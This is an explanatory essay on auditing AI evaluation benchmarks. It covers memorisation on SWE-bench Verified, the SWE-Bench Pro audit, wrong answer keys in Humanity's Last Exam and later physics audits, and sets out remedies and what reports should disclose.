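However, models could solve some of the flawed tasks from memory. The projects are public, so a model's training data can include later versions that contain the original fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which was not in the task description. GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced a parameter with this name.

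OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models had memorized about each task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identifier.

A model that solved all 418 sound tasks and 31 flawed ones would score 89.8%, well above the supposed ceiling. The score also doesn't show how many sound tasks a model solved. A model that scores 80.9% has solved about 404 tasks. If all of these were sound, it solved 97% of the sound tasks. If 31 were flawed tasks that it remembered, it solved only 89% of the sound ones, and it may have remembered some of those too. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark.

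### Judging again without the old label

As in a spot check, experts should record their own label before they see the old one. They also shouldn't know which model wrote the solution or whether anyone marked it as suspicious. The easiest way to hide this is to mix the suspicious solutions with randomly chosen ones and present them all in the same format.

OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro followed part of this advice. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The engineers formed their own view from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automatic analysis. AI agents reviewed the same tasks separately, and a researcher made the final decision on the agents' findings.

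The engineers found 249 broken tasks, and the agents found 200. The engineers were also more than twice as likely to identify weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main fault. When the agents assigned a kind of fault, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. If the engineers had read the analysis first, they might well have followed it more closely and missed some of these faults.

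But the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so we can't tell how many ordinary tasks they would also have called broken, or how many faults the filter missed. A filter that relies partly on failed attempts is especially likely to miss weak tests, because a model that passes them leaves no failure to investigate.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, yet the best model scored 80.3%. If every broken task were unsolvable, no model could score above about 70%. A weak test makes a task easier, so an audit has to count weak tests separately from faults that make a task unsolvable.

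| | Engineers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 249 | 200 |
| Weak tests as the main fault | about 69 | about 30 |
| Other broken tasks | about 180 | about 170 |
| Highest score if no model can pass the others | 75% | 77% |

Weak tests explain only part of the gap. A score of 80.3% means the model passed about 587 tasks. By the engineers' figures, that is at least 36 more than it could have passed if every task with another main fault were unsolvable. A model can sometimes guess an unstated detail from the surrounding code, or remember it. OpenAI had earlier found that models had memorised some material from SWE-Bench Pro, though less than from SWE-bench Verified, and that none had reproduced a complete fix.

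A faulty benchmark can therefore understate a model's ability on some tasks and overstate it on others, and the total score doesn't show which effect is larger. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, but retracted the recommendation after the audit.

### Error rates for each model

The audit should produce a separate false acceptance rate and false rejection rate for each model. This takes care, because it is usually easiest to sample solutions by the label they received.

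Suppose raters accepted 620 of a model's 1,000 solutions and rejected 380. Experts recheck a random 100 from each group and find that 13 of the accepted solutions are incorrect and 16 of the rejected ones are correct. Scaling up gives about 81 false acceptances (13% of 620) and 61 false rejections (16% of 380). The model therefore has about 620 − 81 + 61 = 600 correct solutions and 400 incorrect ones. The raters' false acceptance rate is about 81/400, or 20%, and their false rejection rate is about 61/600, or 10%.

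Reporting the 13% as the false acceptance rate would be a mistake, because it is a share of the accepted solutions, while the false acceptance rate is a share of the wrong ones. The 13% would fall if the model improved, even if the raters stayed the same.

The experts need to check both accepted and rejected solutions. If they checked only the 380 rejected ones and corrected every mistake, the model's score would rise from 62% to 68%, although its true accuracy is 60%. A second, equally good model that nobody rechecked would stay at 62% and seem 6 points worse.

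### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

An audit may find that the reference label was wrong and the raters or the model were right. This has happened on a large scale with Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI.

The way its creators selected questions probably made the problem worse. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that people submitted more than 70,000 questions, and that only the ones several leading models got wrong, about 13,000, went on to human review. A question with a wrong answer key passes this filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key and that the models solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190, along with all 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises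 from 5% to 21% before human review.

Experts with graduate degrees then reviewed the questions in two rounds, and a public bug bounty removed more errors, but many remained. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) certified 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes, revised and certified 1,143, and classed the remaining 689 as uncertain.

First, outside experts checked each question, answer and explanation, while several models tried the question eight times. Internal experts then decided whether to certify the question. If it seemed repairable, two outside teams independently proposed corrections, models suggested others, and the internal experts chose from or combined these proposals. One revised question asked how often a text-generation method accepts a draft when the drafting and checking models are identical. The old answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that different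 computing routines can give slightly different numbers. The new answer is exactly 1, as the theory predicts.

The uncertain group is sensible, because forcing reviewers to choose would have hidden their doubt. Its questions depend on unstated assumptions, unresolved disagreements between experts, or knowledge the reviewers lacked. Each question has a note on the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to settle it.

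Zhai and colleagues report that the models' scores rose by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points on the full set, and by 30 to 40 points on questions with a corrected problem or answer. This implies that only about a quarter of the questions tested had such a correction, so many of the 1,143 revisions must have changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score.

The paper also has small reporting errors, none of which changes the conclusion. Its results table gives a rise of 7.78 points for Gemini 3 Pro, while the text gives 7.58, and the figures for most of the other models have similar mismatches.

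### Whether the revisions favour models

Models helped with the revision and then scored better on the revised questions, so the new answers may lean towards the ones models give. Zhai and colleagues state that human experts made the final decisions and used the models' output only as supporting evidence. However, their appendix includes one prompt for a model to repair an item after reading earlier model responses, and another for a model to choose between candidate repairs. An expert who sees several models give the same answer may accept it too readily.

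Suppose, on each of 100 disputed questions, the models all give the same answer and the answer key gives a different one. The models are right on 80 and the key is right on 20. Reviewers who work independently and make no mistakes would change 80 answers in the key, and the models would score 80%. If the reviewers also wrongly sided with the models on 10 of the other 20, the models would score 90%.

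The published results could fit either explanation. After the revision, Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the corrected questions and 29% on the full set, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 47% and 36%. The corrected questions were therefore easier for these models than the rest. The reviewers may have leaned towards the models' answers. The original filter would also produce this gap, because a fairly easy question could enter the exam only if its key was wrong, and correcting the key makes the question easy again.

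The models gained similar amounts, so there is no sign that the revision favoured one developer. Zhai's team includes members of Alibaba's Qwen team, but Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, near the lower end of the range. Experts could check whether the revisions favour models in general by answering a random sample of the revised questions without seeing any model's output or the old key.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, examined six physics benchmarks, including the 202 HLE physics questions without images. GPT-5.6-Sol failed 98 of them in up to five attempts. Physics PhD students attributed 86 of these failures to a faulty question or answer key, 4 to the automatic grader and 8 to the model. In one case, the key gave −√2 for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative. The person who wrote the key had made a slip in the last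 line, and the correct answer was 2 − √2.

The researchers removed the 86 faulty questions and tested the models again. GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. For CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about condensed matter physics, experts instead reviewed every question, whether or not the model had failed it. They repaired 29 and removed one.

| | Questions | Average score | Average number right |
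|---|---|---|---|
| HLE physics, before | 202 | 47.3% | 95.5 |
| HLE physics, after | 116 | 78.7% | 91.2 |
| CMT-Benchmark, before | 50 | 61.0% | 30.5 |
| CMT-Benchmark, after | 49 | 87.2% | 42.7 |

The model's score on the HLE questions rose only because the researchers removed questions it had failed. The model had solved 104 of the 202 questions within its attempts, or 51%. Removing any 86 of its 98 failures would raise this to 104 out of 116, or 90%. If the 86 questions are faulty, removing them is right, but the higher score is not itself evidence that they are.

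Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the scores before and after the removals cover different questions. They also note that the model often solved questions whose answer key was wrong, so the removed questions weren't simply the ones it couldn't do. But nobody reviewed the HLE answers that the automatic grader had accepted. About a quarter of the full exam is multiple choice, so some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

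The students also saw the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review before they decided. Across the four benchmarks audited this way, two students reviewed 196 questions and gave the same verdict on 71%. In 22 of the 56 disagreements, one student blamed the model and the other didn't. The final count has only 12 model errors, so a third reviewer must have decided the model wasn't at fault in at least 10 of the 22. Those decisions may all have been right, but a review without the AI's opinion would have been more convincing.

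The CMT-Benchmark result is stronger because the model got about 12 more questions right on almost the same set, and the experts had to outline their own approach before they read the reference solution. However, only one expert reviewed each question, and an added assumption can make a question easier as well as clearer. It seems safe to conclude that the original benchmarks considerably understated what these models can do. The size of the correction is less certain, especially for HLE.

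### New versions of the exam

HLE's creators now maintain a corrected version called HLE-Rolling. They released its latest edition on 17 September 2026, after a year of internal checks and comments from outside experts. Scale Labs describe it as a replacement to use once models reach the original's "noise ceiling", where most remaining failures come from faulty questions.

They also replaced some easy questions with harder ones that they had kept private. Corrected answer keys tend to raise a score and harder questions lower it, so scores on HLE-Rolling can't show the effect of the corrections alone.

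Another version, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it makes up 10% of the company's overall index of model ability. Artificial Analysis runs each question once, so a score near 70% has a margin of error of almost 3 points from the choice of questions alone. With HLE-Verified and the original, at least four versions are now in use, so a score on Humanity's Last Exam is hard to interpret unless the report names the version.

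### When the model is right and the experts are wrong

As models improve, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of the disagreements between model and key. Suppose that 5% of keys are wrong and that errors in the keys and the model's answers are independent. If the model is right 70% of the time, it will be right and the key wrong in about 10% of their disagreements. This share rises to about half if the model is right 95% of the time, and to about 71% if it is right 98% of the time.

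Something similar happened in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a test of physics calculations. It used 50 unpublished research problems from experts, who could typically solve a problem in their own field in about a day or less. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right when it could search the web. The researchers first thought it had made several more errors, but when they reviewed these cases with the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. The model's answer matched the corrected solution in every case.

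The experts presumably knew the model's answer by then, which might have influenced them, although anyone can redo a calculation. The answers were also numbers that were hard to guess, so when a model and an expert independently reach the same number, both are very probably right. But some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so their answers weren't always independent of the model's.

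After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues also found that two questions did not fully specify which conventions to use, so more than one answer was defensible. They changed the key to accept the conventions the agents had used. This is fair to those agents, but a future agent could choose another reasonable convention and still be marked wrong. Rewriting the questions would be a more lasting repair.

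Each agent ran only once on each set-up. With 49 of 50 answers correct, the 95% interval for an agent's accuracy on similar problems is about 89% to almost 100%. A single undetected error in the answer key would change the score by 2 percentage points.

### Correct, relabel, rerun or withdraw

What the organisers should do depends on whether the existing ratings can still answer the question.

| What the audit finds | Remedy |
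|---|---|
| Sound ratings, but an error in the analysis or the text | Correct the figures and publish a notice |
| Wrong labels in a group that the organisers can identify | Relabel that group for every model |
| Rating errors throughout, with known rates for each model | Correct the scores statistically and give wider intervals |
| Raters saw the wrong solutions, or saw the models in a fixed order | Rerun the affected part |
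| Questions that nobody can settle, or answers that models have memorised | Withdraw the questions or the whole benchmark |

Researchers rarely publish corrections. Thomson and colleagues learned that between 2013 and 2022, one leading language-research journal published only one notice about a flaw in how an experiment was run. They found flaws easily, so many errors have probably gone uncorrected.

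Relabelling is often the best use of a limited budget, as long as the new labels follow the same rule for every model. Organisers should keep the old labels, give the new set a version number, and publish results for both. Readers can then see how much of a change in score comes from the model and how much from the revision.

Relabelling can't fix a faulty design in a study of how people read. If a legibility campaign showed solutions in a fixed order, experts can establish which solutions are correct, but they can't recover how raters would have judged them in a random order. The organisers have to collect new ratings to learn that. If they can't afford to, they can still publish the old ratings with a clear warning and a weaker claim.

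Withdrawing a benchmark wastes a lot of work, and OpenAI did it only after models had nearly reached the limit of what the benchmark could measure. A benchmark in which 16% of the tasks are flawed can still separate a model that scores 30% from one that scores 60%, but it is much less useful for comparing models that score 79% and 81%.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can do this kind of checking only if the report gives them enough information. They can't count on getting it later, as the 13% response in Thomson's project shows. Ideally, researchers also publish the individual ratings, with random codes in place of the raters' identifiers.

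| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Who the raters were, and how the organisers recruited, tested and paid them | Specialists and ordinary readers miss different errors |
| The full instructions, with the dates of any changes | Two reasonable readings of "minor gap" can move a score by 20 points |
| How the organisers chose the problems, which version they used and what share of the solutions was correct | Rater accuracy depends on this mix even if the raters' error rates stay the same |
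| The order in which raters saw the solutions | Practice or fatigue can look like a difference between models |
| The time limit and permitted tools | An error made in 45 seconds may disappear with more time or a calculator |
| The exclusion rule, when the organisers wrote it, and the results without it | Removing low scorers raises average accuracy even when they were only unlucky |
| False acceptance and false rejection rates for each model, with intervals and the source of the reference labels | A single accuracy figure can hide a model whose mistakes are unusually convincing |
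| Which campaign each figure comes from | Readers may otherwise compare results from different raters, time limits or sets of solutions |

The last item belongs next to the figure and in the abstract. Kirchner and colleagues left the faults of their pilot out of their abstract.
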